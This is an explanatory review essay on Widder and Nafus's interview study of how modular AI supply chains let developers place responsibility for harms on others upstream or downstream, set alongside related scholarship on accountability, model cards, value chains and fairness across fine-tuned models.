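# Dislocated accountabilities: how modular AI supply chains diffuse responsibility for harms

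## Shared responsibility in modular software before the study

Developers usually build AI products by combining datasets, code and models that other people made. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) argue that this lets each developer recognise a possible harm but regard addressing it as the job of someone earlier or later in the chain. David Gray Widder, then at Carnegie Mellon University, and Dawn Nafus of Intel Labs based the argument on interviews with 27 AI engineers. The journal version, *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, appeared in *Big Data & Society* in 2023.

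Widder and Nafus give the example of a surveillance system that detects people at the perimeter of a power plant. Academic researchers publish the method. Other programmers develop it further and release it in an open-source library as a pretrained model, which has already learned from examples and can be adjusted for a particular job. A systems integrator, a firm that assembles bought-in parts for a client, then retrains the model on site to work with the plant's existing hardware and software. If the plant has skilled staff, they may adapt it again. The example is schematic, but the pattern was already common. Widder and Nafus cite Thomas, who observed that by 2018 computer vision professionals expected to start from open-source tools and pretrained algorithms.

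The people and organisations along this route form an AI supply chain. Upstream means nearer to the general components, such as the research and the library. Downstream means nearer to the finished use and the people it affects, here anyone who walks along the fence. The terms are relative, so the integrator is downstream of the library's maintainers but upstream of the plant. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, add that the distinction blurs when one party holds several positions. For example, if the plant sent its footage back to the maintainers to improve the model, it would be both their supplier and their customer.

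Suppose the detector misses people in poor light and a trespassing child is harmed. The researchers published a general method and never saw the plant. The maintainers trained the model on the photographs they had. The integrator accepted the model as supplied and tuned it, and the plant's security staff chose how sensitive the alarm should be. Each contributed something, and each can blame another with some justification. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder complained that people debating regulation too often picture AI as the creation of one monolithic actor.

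### What an interface hides

Widder and Nafus connect this situation to modularity, the practice of dividing a large program into self-contained parts. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), a classic account of how to make the division, David Parnas compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, rotates each one by repeatedly moving its first word to the end (so "power plant safety" also yields "plant safety power" and "safety power plant"), and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

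The conventional design has one module for each step in a flowchart: read, rotate, alphabetise, print. Every module depends on how the program stores text in memory, with four characters packed into each unit of storage, so a programmer who changes the packing has to change every module. Parnas's alternative confines that knowledge to a single line-storage module. The others call a function, CHAR(r,w,c), which returns the c-th character of the w-th word in the r-th line. Other programmers see only the interface, which consists of the function's name and the number and type of its inputs. They don't see how the module finds the character, so its author can change the method without consulting anyone.

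Parnas called this principle information hiding. It speeds up work because groups can write separate modules with little communication, and they can start sooner because they have to agree only on some simple functions, not on elaborate shared tables. It also lets people specialise, because nobody has to master the whole program to work on a part. Parnas applied the principle strictly, even to his own work. His rotation module guaranteed the order of the rotated lines, and he called this a design error because other programmers did not need to know the order.

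His evidence was modest. The indexing program was small enough for a good programmer to finish in a week or two, and his claim that his design was easier to understand was a subjective judgement. The later studies that Widder and Nafus review have mixed findings. Modular programs may need fewer and easier repairs, but too many small modules can lead to errors at the interfaces between them.

Parnas described a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". By responsibility he meant a share of the work, and his article does not discuss harm to people outside the project. Widder and Nafus use "modularity" more broadly, for the technique and for the beliefs, habits and divisions of labour that go with it. They draw on earlier scholars who held that programmers trained to set aside other people's code can come to set aside the people whom the code affects. This link between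 code and people is an interpretation, and much of their argument depends on it. A sceptic could say that engineers ignore downstream harm because their employers pay them to ship products, however the code is organised. Widder and Nafus grant that profit matters, but reply that modularity is so central to daily technical practice that it shapes how developers see the other pressures.

A module's interface can also hide technical information that the integrator needs. In the indexing program, the hidden decision about how to pack characters does not affect the resulting index. A trained person detector has an equally simple interface, which takes an image and returns the locations of any people, but the hidden decisions about its training photographs affect whom it finds. If those photographs include few night scenes, the integrator needs to know, but cannot learn this from the interface.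 Renting a model makes the problem worse. Cobbe and colleagues describe cloud services in which the customer sends data to the provider's system and receives a result, while the provider keeps control of the model. An integrator who downloads a model can at least keep the copy they tested.

### Many hands

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people helped to produce. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), in which she and three co-authors returned to that essay, explains that she took her account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. On this account, people are to blame for a harm when they caused it by acting faultily. They are accountable, in Nissenbaum's sense,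 when they step forward to answer for it. When many people contribute, the most noticeable causes of a mishap are often some distance from where someone made the decisions.

Nissenbaum traced the difficulty through four levels. No one person makes all the decisions when a company produces software. Within the company, separate groups of engineers write separate modules, and the system often also depends on software from other organisations. Whole systems rely on other systems, which may be unreliable or connect badly. When hardware is involved, investigators may struggle to tell a fault in the code from a fault in the machine. Her point about components written by others matters most for the power plant, because the library's maintainers may have built on someone else's library, which leaves no fixed limit on who might be held accountable.

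Even a manufacturer can lose track of what it has reused. AECL drew on software from earlier models when it built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Leveson recounts in *Safeware* that AECL's quality assurance manager told a user that the company had written the Therac-20 and Therac-25 programs independently from a common base. The manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 also contained some Therac-20 routines. The reuse came to light only when someone discovered that the Therac-20 had a bug connected with one of the Therac-25 accidents.

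Many hands was one of Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. *Therac-25*, a teaching case from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, applies all four to the radiation machine.

Machine learning extends the problem, because developers now reuse trained models as well as code. Cooper and colleagues give the example of BERT, a language model that smaller companies and individuals can use as it is or adapt to their own purposes. Many people have already worked on such a model before it becomes one component of a system that involves many more. Its makers design it for general use, and harm can arise when that design does not suit an adopter's specific use. Cooper and colleagues distinguish the producer's responsibility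 to state the limits of appropriate use from the adopter's responsibility to check that the component suits the job. At the power plant, the maintainers would be responsible for telling the integrator the conditions in which they had tested the model, and the integrator would be responsible for testing it at the fence, at night. Deciding how much blame falls on each is hard, but Cooper and colleagues call tracing such harms an addressable technical challenge.

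Nissenbaum worried that nobody would take responsibility, whether from honest puzzlement or deliberate avoidance. Widder and Nafus describe a slightly different problem, in which engineers could see that harm was possible but sincerely thought that dealing with it was outside their role.

### Suchman's located accountability

Widder and Nafus drew on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman to think about what such engineers do owe. Suchman, who had worked inside a multinational technology company for twenty years, asked how people should work with one another while they are still making a technology, whereas Nissenbaum had asked who should answer for a harm.

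Suchman (2002), in *Located accountabilities in technology production*, objects to what she calls design from nowhere, in which anonymous designers deliver solutions to equally anonymous users. Manufacturers try to turn systems into commodities that they can separate from the place of production and export in bulk. This arrangement encourages designers to be ignorant of their own position in the relations that make a system work, and once they lose sight of those relations, nobody can say where responsibility lies. She also describes a "detached intimacy", in which technical workers become absorbed in their own professional world and their employer's, and in effect surrender responsibility to the terms of their employment.

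Her account of production would apply to the power plant with few changes. Product developers hand a technology to sales and marketing, who enable its hand-off to outside developers and system integrators. It then passes through purchasers and local implementers to end users. Each group is a black box to the others. Every hand-off takes work to fit the technology to its new setting, and that work goes largely unseen.

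Suchman's alternative is located accountability. It builds on the argument of Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, that all knowledge comes from a particular position and is therefore partial. Suchman concludes that because developers see from somewhere, they are personally responsible for what they see and build from there. She asks them to treat their work as entry into a set of working relations and to consider, at each turn, how to proceed responsibly. She does not ask them to control everything that follows, and says that control over design is "in any case illusory". The library's maintainers could not foresee every fence, but they could find out who was adapting their model and what those people had learned about its failures.

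Suchman's own example comes from a large law firm. Attorneys told her team that the staff who coded case documents for a database did mindless, routine work suited to automation or outsourcing. The team watched the coders and found that the job took interpretation and judgement, so they worked with the coders and their supervisor on a prototype that would relieve the tedium and leave the judgement to people. A designer who had relied on the attorneys' description would probably have built something else. However, the project stopped at the research prototype, and Suchman says she only partly achieved the practice she recommends. Her essay also has no rule for dividing blame or damages among firms, so it would be of little help to a court deciding who should compensate the injured child's family.

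### Guidelines, checklists and model cards

By the time Widder and Nafus began their study, many large technology companies had responsible AI programmes and commonly instructed engineers in their guidelines to consider how a system might cause harm. Researchers and companies had turned such principles into forms and procedures. Teams use checklists, such as the one for AI fairness that Madaio and colleagues studied in 2020, to review common ways a project goes wrong. A model card, a format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, documents a model's intended uses, tests and known limits. Gebru and colleagues' datasheets, published in 2021, document datasets in a similar way.

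These documents can counteract information hiding by recording some of what an interface leaves out. Cobbe and colleagues distinguish accountability as a virtue, such as openness, from accountability as a mechanism, in which somebody must explain themselves to a body that can impose consequences. Documentation proposals often aim at the virtue, which is a weakness because a company can publish a thorough model card without any regulator, customer or affected person gaining the power to question it.

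Widder and Nafus object to the assumption that whoever fills in the form can see and control the whole system. They call this assumption panoptical, a word that recalls the prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. Their objection applies most strongly to inventories that treat every developer as equally able to trace a harm from start to finish. It applies less to an ethics toolkit that Vallor and colleagues published in 2018, which prompts users to look for a combination or cascade of causes, although a team may still be unable to see or influence the cascade. Model cards require less foresight, and Widder and Nafus thought them promising if later developers could add to them.

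At the power plant, the maintainers could describe the training photographs but would have to guess about the fence, while the integrator would know the fence and might know nothing about the photographs. If neither can answer a question, or each expects the other to answer it, a flaw may remain for people at the plant to discover. Widder and Nafus call such a flaw ethical debt, a term they take from Casey Fiesler and Natalie Garrett for unaddressed flaws that developers leave for later developers or users to deal with. The consequences often fall on someone who never agreed to bear them, in this case the child at the fence.

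## The interviews with 27 AI engineers, 2022 to 2023

Widder and Nafus asked engineers whether they saw dealing with such flaws as part of their job. Both came to the question through their work. In This Anthro Life's podcast interview *Developing Responsible AI with David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus* (2023), Nafus recalls that Intel released some AI models and had many customers who used AI, and that working out where the company's responsibilities began and ended became part of her job. Widder, then a doctoral student in software engineering, met her during an internship at Intel.

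The researchers recruited 27 people through public emails, existing contacts, paid services and snowball sampling, in which participants suggest other participants. The participants were in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, four researchers from three universities, and seven contributors to six open-source projects. Participants included machine learning engineers, research scientists, system integrators and project managers. One participant identified as a woman and the rest as men.

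Most interviews took an hour by teleconference, though some took 30 minutes and others two hours. They were semi-structured, so the interviewer had topics to cover but could follow up on what people said. Widder and Nafus wrote descriptive memos after interviews, Widder kept a running memo on emerging themes, and the two discussed those themes every week. They also disclosed that one of them was a responsible AI practitioner at a large company and the other an early-career software engineering researcher.

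This method suits a study of how people reason, but it gives little evidence of how common each kind of reasoning is. Widder and Nafus do not name the companies or say how many participants came from each. Several participants complain about an internal ethics assessment, and if many of them had the same employer, some of the patterns could reflect that employer's habits.

The September 2022 preprint quotes the participants at length. The abstract of the June 2023 revision keeps the main finding, that participants often did not see the questions in responsible AI guidelines as within their "agency, capability, or responsibility to address". But in the revised abstract Widder and Nafus call the supply chain "imagined" and drop a closing call to think in terms of value chains instead of supply chains. This is mostly a change of emphasis, since in the preprint they already treated the chain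 as the developers' own picture of their work, which leaves out many of their actual relationships.

### Three developers

In that picture, a component far upstream has many possible uses, and its maker has little control over them. Each step towards a particular product narrows the uses and gives the developer more control. Widder and Nafus illustrate this with developers at three levels.

An academic near the top of the supply chain had worked on a way to optimise machine learning models. He described it as a "general procedure" with potentially endless applications. When asked whether any use of it would concern him, he could think only of general ways people abuse machine learning, and did not believe his method added to them. The preprint also quotes a participant high in the chain who compared the work to making pipe-making equipment. The participant did not know how to stop a customer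 from buying the equipment and making gun barrels with it, "because I didn't make the gun".

The academic has a point, since he could not list every future user and other optimisation methods were available. Widder and Nafus reply that he overlooks a direct contribution, because a procedure that makes models work better also makes harmful models work better. Their reply seems right, but it does not tell him what to do next.

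An engineer in the middle of the supply chain built machine translation demos and benchmarks from an open-source framework and existing models, then released them as open source. He had chosen the framework but did not take full responsibility for it, because other people had written it. He did not expect anyone to check his demos for bias, because his audience cared about performance numbers such as speed. He was somewhat concerned that his company's logo would be on the work, but he thought that any engineer who used it would know what bias meant and that final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

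Widder and Nafus did not think he was making excuses. He had begun the interview by apologising that his "very simple" project would be little help to ethics research. They also noticed that he and others often described their own choices in the passive voice, as when he said that the data "was taken from official available sources". His reasoning depends on the next engineer doing the check. A client who sees a polished demo from a known company might equally assume the company has already done it.

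The developer closest to a finished product was a technical lead at a company that built virtual reality services for defence clients. He worried about flaws in the code because they would make the company look bad. But he was glad that program managers stood between the engineers and the users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". When colleagues pulled him into conversations with customers, he saw this as a fault in the process, which the company was working to correct. Widder and Nafus point out that this arrangement could let an engineer who might object to training military drone pilots avoid knowing much about it.

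He was far more alert to problems elsewhere in the chain. His product ran on Facebook's Oculus headsets and reached customers through Facebook's platform, and he did not trust Facebook. He said building on it was like "putting our foundation on sand". Widder and Nafus interpret this as a fear of bearing a supplier's ethical debt. He also said that his company would always vet its customers to some degree, which the makers of a freely downloadable library cannot do.

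The virtual reality lead, who worked closest to end users, accepted some responsibility but still wanted other people to do the work that might have shown him how the product affected anyone. This suggests that distance from the end user does not fully explain how much responsibility developers accept. Widder and Nafus conclude that modular work lets developers place responsibility elsewhere, whatever their position in the supply chain. The comparison is only suggestive, because the developers also differed in employer, product and seniority.

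### What keeps developers apart

Widder and Nafus looked for habits that separate people at every level. The most obvious is the division of labour. One engineer said that nobody above him had told him to worry about responsible AI and that he had no time for it in his working week. At another company, a user experience researcher whose job involved talking to customers left the ethics assessment to the software engineers because it "was not my role". He nevertheless saw value in someone like him filling it in.

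Specialisation also left people without knowledge they needed. A student building cancer detection software did not know what the X-ray machine looked like or how its light levels affected his images. Widder and Nafus argue that better documentation of the dataset would not have solved this, because he was poorly placed to interpret it. That may be too pessimistic, since even a student could understand a plain warning that some hospitals took darker images.

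Other participants doubted they had the authority to answer. An engineer on a body scanning product hesitated over assessment questions about the wider business because answering them felt like overstepping. Another learned from an executive announcement that his company had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part in it.

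Ethics work also had low status. Developers encountered it as one of the "release steps", the administrative tasks a company requires before it releases code. "Every task can be a trap," one developer said, meaning that it could take a surprising amount of time. Teams often gave the work to contractors, one of whom wrote the first model card for his team's assessment. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) gives more detail from a larger set of 75 interviews, which apparently includes some of the same ones. One machine learning engineer had a master's degree and was the only woman on her team. After she figured out the release steps for one product, her colleagues left them to her for every later product.

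Participants talked about scale, meaning growth in data, users and customers, in two ways. Some regretted its effects. A user experience researcher on an open-source machine learning framework knew all his current clients and believed none did anything harmful, but he did not see how he could keep track of 10,000. The virtual reality lead said someone from his team had met most of the company's customers in person, which "doesn't scale". Others treated growth as a reason not to address ethics. One said his company was too focused on gaining users for ethical AI to be a big concern, and another feared that raising it with every customer would lose sales.

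Many open-source contributors also felt detached because they believe developers should not control what others do with their code. Yet an upstream developer can have some influence without full control. One participant's team removed parts of its tools that made it too easy to turn a face detector, which only finds faces, into a system that identifies people. Anyone could still train such a system, but it would take more work.

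### What reconnects them

Developers did think about harm when they saw themselves as something other than the owner of a module. Many of their employers told them to be "customer-centric", and some took this seriously. The team behind the body scanning product, which let people track their body composition, held structured sessions to imagine how someone might have a bad experience with it. They also scanned their own bodies and told each other how they felt about the results. The engineer who described this credited the trust within the team rather than anything the company had done.

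Concern for customers does not cover everyone a system affects. On the podcast, Widder gave the example of predictive policing, where the police are the users but the people whose future crimes the software claims to predict are not. At the power plant, a vendor could fully satisfy the security staff without ever considering the trespassing child.

Concern about reputation extended further down the supply chain. One participant's company cancelled a contract after news reports that the customer was using his team's framework unethically. He said public perception has "a direct impact on your bottom line", which is what makes owners act. Some participants saw responsible AI as a way to win sales. Others were suspicious of it. One wondered whether senior executives were using "ethical AI" as a buzzword, and another took Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru as a sign that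 companies care about ethics only until it affects their business. Concern about reputation can prompt a company to act only when somebody finds out about the misuse, as the press had in the case of the cancelled contract.

Participants faced harder questions from friends and relatives than in the assessments. When one participant told people he worked in AI, they replied that he was helping to kill people with drones. He worked on a general-purpose framework and was unsure how involved he was, but he could not tell them that AI was not used that way. Another participant wanted his employer to tell him where his software was used and for what purpose.

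In the clearest case of resistance, a client asked an engineer's team for what it called object tracking. The engineer looked through the training videos and saw garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night. The system would follow their movements and might record someone taking a break as doing nothing. Nobody on her team much wanted the job, so they kept giving it a low priority until the client withdrew.

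Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person to inspect the videos, in which case the division of labour had kept everyone else from seeing their contents. They call her resistance soft because it relied on individual inaction rather than open confrontation with the client. The engineer whose colleagues left her with the release steps was also a woman. Since the study interviewed only one woman, these are presumably the same person, and two of its most memorable findings probably rest on a single interview.

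Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in *It's about power*, for which they surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. One respondent, asked to build a system that would get around spam filters, deliberately built a poor one. Another only pretended to complete the task. Refusing openly did not always stop a project. One respondent turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and regretted not taking the job and doing it badly.

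### Why bias and privacy get attention

Participants readily discussed some harms as part of their work, especially bias and privacy. According to Widder and Nafus, this happens only when the public is already worried about the issue and a team can turn it into a self-contained task that does not slow development.

Bias met the first condition after the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, documented racial and gender disparities in commercial face analysis. It met the second when a team could measure a model's error rates for different groups and try to reduce the gap. For privacy, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gave developers a shared vocabulary, a procedure to follow, and outside enforcement. Nearly half the participants mentioned privacy laws or similar structures in their company or industry.

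A participant who did AI research for the military wanted more discussion of bias in cyber weapons, by which he meant bias that can be identified mathematically. He was less concerned about bias in his customers' decisions about whom to target. An engineer can test a model for bias without involving the customer, but questioning the customer's choice of targets puts the contract in doubt.

This is probably the study's most useful explanation, because it covers both what developers take on and what they leave out. But it does not clearly show that modularity, rather than money, is the cause of those choices. An employer who cares only about sales would also prefer ethics work that is cheap, self-contained and helps the company avoid fines.

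### How well the evidence supports the explanation

The interviews are good evidence that engineers in several kinds of organisation could recognise a harm and still think that dealing with it was someone else's job. They are weaker evidence about what those engineers did. Widder and Nafus did not follow components between organisations or measure any resulting harm, so they could not check whether the translation client tested for bias or how carefully the virtual reality company vetted its customers. Widder and colleagues warn that hindsight and a wish to look good can distort self-reports like those in their own survey. People talking to an ethics researcher may well exaggerate their concern.

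Showing that modularity causes the pattern is harder still, because Widder and Nafus had no comparison group of engineers who build a whole product together and know the people it affects. They mention companies that build and deploy systems in-house, but do not compare engineers there with the rest. We therefore can't tell from the interviews whether developers would accept more responsibility if their work were less modular.

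*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an earlier interview study, similarly found that developers ultimately passed the main responsibility to their users, even when they were committed to preventing harm. It did not attribute this to modularity. The developers usually thought about responsibility in terms of money, customer relations or the law, but one who worked on healthcare AI felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. This is consistent with the idea that developers feel more responsible when they are closer to the people affected. However, the developers in this study may also have relied on modular software, so it does not provide a comparison with non-modular development.

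The main rival explanation is that developers lack power. Many of the engineers Widder and colleagues studied treated a problem as theirs but failed to get it fixed. One noticed that rounding GPS coordinates would wrongly deny people flood insurance. He proposed that the software flag borderline properties for a further check. The client told him she did not care, and his manager threatened to fire him if he did not do the work. Others said they could not risk their income or a visa that depended on their job.

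These engineers volunteered because they already had ethical concerns, so their interviews are not evidence of how often developers feel this way. Their experience also does not rule out an effect of modularity. Widder connected modularity with lack of power on the podcast when he said that "power is modularized itself", meaning that people control only their own part of the chain. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving engineers time and authority to deal with harms while leaving the software as modular as before. If the engineers then took on the work, lack of power would be the better explanation.

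Widder and Nafus allowed for the profit motive in the preprint, but Widder (2023) makes a stronger causal claim in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*. He writes that the supply chain leads people to disavow responsibility because it "fractures the knowledge" that ethics work requires. This explanation fits the student and the X-ray machine well, but the translation engineer already knew that his output might be biased. He lacked a reason to think that checking it was his job, and more information about the framework would not have given him one.

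The interviews also describe AI development before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, two months after the preprint appeared. The participants worked on things like computer vision, translation and speech recognition, often with components that they could download and modify. Later research only partly covers development since then. Widder continued interviewing until late 2023 and still found that technologists regarded ethics work as a chore, but he does not separate the later interviews from the earlier ones. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research up to August 2025, most studies of responsible AI practice still concerned predictive or traditional machine learning. *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (2024) draws on interviews with 71 people at 10 organisations that develop, deploy or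 use large language models, but the questions were mainly about trust between the people in the chain.

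## Proposed remedies and the scholarly response since 2023

Widder and Nafus proposed three remedies in the preprint but did not test them. In their account, the choice depends on whether one wants to keep modularity, work around it or give it up.

### Three remedies

Companies could work within modularity by passing a model card along with the model, with each organisation adding what it knew about the model's flaws and uses. At the power plant, the maintainers would describe the training photographs and the integrator would add the results of tests at the fence. Inside each company, a manager would decide which questions belong to developers and which to sales, legal or user experience staff. Widder and Nafus admit the irony that this approach reinforces the division of labour.

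This would be the easiest remedy to adopt, because nobody has to give up specialisation or growth. But information would still flow mainly downstream, so the maintainers might never learn what happened at the fence. People outside the supply chain would also have no obvious way to add to the card, and the injured child's family would still depend on a journalist or regulator to raise it. Another possible problem is that, according to the interviews, teams already treated model cards as a chore for contractors, and a longer card would add to the work.

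Companies could instead strengthen the interfaces between organisations as well as between pieces of code. Contracts would require suppliers to provide model cards. Customers would routinely ask whether people had consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it had been paid fairly, as buyers of physical goods commonly do. Suppliers could also make misuse harder without claiming to prevent it, as one team did by removing tools that made it easier to go from face detection to face recognition. The Ethical Source movement similarly tries to use software licences to put legal obstacles in the way of harmful uses.

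This approach builds on relationships that companies already have, and Widder and Nafus think stronger shared norms could grow out of it. However, some companies can't answer such questions freely. Widder and Nafus cite Winecoff and Watkins, who found that AI entrepreneurs had to hide their ethics work from investors who did not want them to admit limitations. Companies could also continue to address ethics late, and the people affected might still have no say.

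Strengthening the interfaces seems the most practical remedy, because a customer's question gives developers a business reason to look into a harm. But it works only if the supplier needs the sale and the customer cares about the answer, and a plant manager who wants a cheap alarm may never ask about trespassing children.

Rejecting modularity would mean building software for a particular use with the people it affects. Widder and Nafus's example is Mary Gray's work with community health workers in North Carolina, who were trying to make vaccine access fairer for Black and Latinx communities. The collaboration took 19 months of weekly meetings and six months of biweekly ones, and produced a patient intake form. Gray acknowledged that computer scientists would consider this a waste of engineering time when the team could have used an off-the-shelf form.

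Each side can spot harms the other would miss. A project would also pay the people who contribute their knowledge, and the two sides might decide together not to build any AI. This approach takes time and money and limits the project's reach. Widder and Nafus also ask what such a team should do about compilers and libraries from companies it objects to. Their example is an intake form, which does not need a pretrained model, so it avoids the hardest version of that question. A community group that wanted a person detector would probably still have to start with someone else's model.

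### Supply chain or value chain

Widder and Nafus dropped the call for value chain thinking when they revised their abstract. The revised abstract describes the supply chain as imagined, as the body of the preprint already did. The preprint took one meaning of "value chain" from management research, where it refers to activities that combine to give companies a shared competitive advantage. It took another from a study of precision agriculture, where the term covered many kinds of tangled relationships, not necessarily linear ones. These meanings are quite different, since a supplier and a client can share a competitive advantage at the expense of the person their product monitors.

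Widder soon returned to the term "supply chain" in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2023; journal version 2025), written with Blair Attard-Frost, a researcher at the University of Toronto. They complain that policymakers and researchers use the term interchangeably with "value chain". On their account, a supply chain is a line of tasks that ends when someone consumes the product. A value chain consists of recurring relationships in particular settings, through which people provide resources to one another and may value the results differently.

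The choice of term affects what an investigator looks for. Supply chains and value chains both include data and models moving downstream. Attard-Frost and Widder argue that only a value chain also includes the money, information and knowledge that move back up, and the energy, water and minerals that AI consumes. At the power plant, a supply chain map would show who provided the model, while a value chain map would also show who profited from it and whether the guards had a way to tell the maintainers that the model missed people at night.

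The distinction between value chains and supply chains is less clear than Attard-Frost and Widder suggest. They still define value chains as "linear networking structures", although linearity is one of their complaints about supply chains. Manufacturers' supply chains also include minerals and fuel, so the concept of a supply chain can cover these even though writers on AI tend to leave them out. Attard-Frost and Widder support their theory with a review of 67 sources, chosen to represent a wide range of known benefits and harms. The review therefore shows that the value chain concept is broad, but gives little evidence that using it reduces harm.

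A broader map could make the problem of many hands worse, because it adds more people to blame. The best reply is that Widder and Nafus were more interested in finding places where someone could act than in dividing up blame. For that purpose, it helps to know about a neglected line of communication between the guards and the maintainers.

### Whether developers feel responsible

In *Excuses, excuses*, Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) are less forgiving of engineers who say that dealing with a harm is someone else's job. They ask when a professional role can justify ignoring wider moral concerns, and conclude that the way developers are now treated, as central to the business of AI but marginal as moral agents, is unjustifiable. They also reread existing studies and find evidence that developers feel responsible for more than their role. On this reading, developers lack a strong community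 that could scrutinise their choices, and often a workplace that lets them act on their values.

Widder and Nafus had noticed something similar, although this seems to contradict the interviews. They wrote that developers were "perfectly capable of being aware of harm once they step outside their role". The participant whose friends told him he was helping to kill people with drones did not dismiss the charge. The disagreement is mostly about how to interpret such moments. Widder and Nafus treat them as opportunities to build better working relationships, while Griffin, Green and Welie take them as signs that developers have a professional conscience but no way to act on it.

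Other research gives some support to both views. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. In *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, Griffin (2024) lists the narrow scope of technical practice among the barriers to ethical skill, along with too little time for reflection and incentives that favour profit and prestige. This narrow scope is close to what Widder and Nafus mean by modularity, but Griffin treats it as one barrier among several.

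A professional community would be a useful addition to the three remedies. It could have given the engineer who found the videos of garment workers somewhere besides her own team to take her concerns. It would do less for an engineer whose manager threatens to fire him, unless it also had some power over employers, as the medical and legal professions sometimes do.

### Too many responsible people

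Philosophers often worry that AI creates responsibility gaps, in which nobody is morally responsible for a harm because nobody had enough control or foresight. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that usually too many people are responsible. By responsibility he means answerability. People are answerable for a harm, even if they did nothing wrong, when they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

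His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver, through bad luck, runs over a child. If the driver said the death had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the family a second time. He owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he took every precaution and could not stop.

Kiener then imagines a self-driving car whose software speeds up whenever the road looks clear. The software misclassifies a brief gap in fog as a clear road, and the car skids because its owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that the engineer and the owner are both answerable for the whole crash. A larger contribution may give someone a stronger duty to answer, but no one is excused because others also contributed.

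In another version, the owner's settings make the car accelerate. If they had not, a fault in the engineer's backup system would have done so. Only the owner is answerable, because the backup played no part. This case counts against upstream developers who argue that someone else would have released a similar component anyway. On Kiener's view, that alternative component is like the unused backup and does not excuse the people whose component contributed to the harm.

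At the power plant, the maintainers, the integrator and the security staff could all owe the child's family an answer. This is compatible with what Widder and Nafus found, since they studied what engineers believe about their jobs and Kiener is asking what people owe. Many people can be answerable even if each thinks someone else should answer. But Kiener's argument would not persuade all of them, because it assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI has an obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with it. The academic with a "general procedure" would dispute that assumption.

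Kiener accepts that an abundance of responsibility creates its own dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical and picking out a few people is arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that people can volunteer to take responsibility, which gives others permission to hold them to it, but companies expecting a lawsuit have little reason to volunteer. His remark that it may be appropriate to approach the people with the greatest responsibility first is more promising. That makes the choice less arbitrary, although measuring someone's contribution is hard and depends partly on one's theory of causation.

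### Components that do not stay separate

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) also challenges the word "modularity", arguing that AI components blend like the ingredients of a soup rather than staying separate. When a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data), it is hard to tell from the result what each component contributed, because different combinations of upstream models and training could have produced the same behaviour.

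Widder and Nafus could reply that they were describing how engineers organise and think about their work. That reply is sound, but it makes the problem look worse, because engineers divide responsibility as if the components were separate even though the components' effects combine.

Hopkins and colleagues ran two sets of experiments on how this affects downstream developers. In one, they imagined a hiring tool whose developer must explain the tool's decisions but cannot inspect the suppliers' models, and so has to combine its own explanation with theirs. Each explanation comes from LIME, which makes small changes to an input, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple linear approximation. Every approximation contains some error, and combining them can compound it. For a single line of models, they proved an upper bound on the expected error, and this bound can grow exponentially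 with the number of models.

They then simulated branching supply chains with small neural networks trained on artificial data, varying the number of supplier levels and the number of suppliers per model. In each of 50 trials, they compared the combined explanation with one calculated from access to the whole system, on 100 inputs with 12 features each. The two explanations diverged further as the chain became longer or wider. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have to change more about themselves to get a different decision.

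Hopkins and colleagues conclude that any information passed along a supply chain needs care. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it tested explanations calculated from other explanations. For example, a model card's statement that the training data included few night scenes does not become less accurate when three companies forward it.

In the other set of experiments, Hopkins and colleagues trained image models to tell land birds from water birds, and treated the photograph's background as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute such as race. The upstream developer trained a base model to minimise classification errors plus a penalty for unfairness. The downstream developer then fine-tuned that model with its own fairness penalty. The researchers used three definitions of fairness and varied the weight of the penalties from 0 to 25.6, training more than 10,000 models in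 total.

As the upstream penalty grew stronger, the downstream developer faced a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The upstream choice of fairness definition also affected the achievable results more than the downstream choice did. Their mathematical analysis indicates that a downstream developer can undo an upstream constraint, but only by compromising its other aims. They do not conclude that upstream developers should ignore fairness, since leaving it out is also a design choice.

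This is a good technical argument against the translation engineer's view that final responsibility lay with the client. By the time the client checks for bias, earlier choices may have made some problems hard to fix. But the evidence comes from one fairly small type of image model and one dataset, so it is a weak guide to how large the effect would be in a modern language model.

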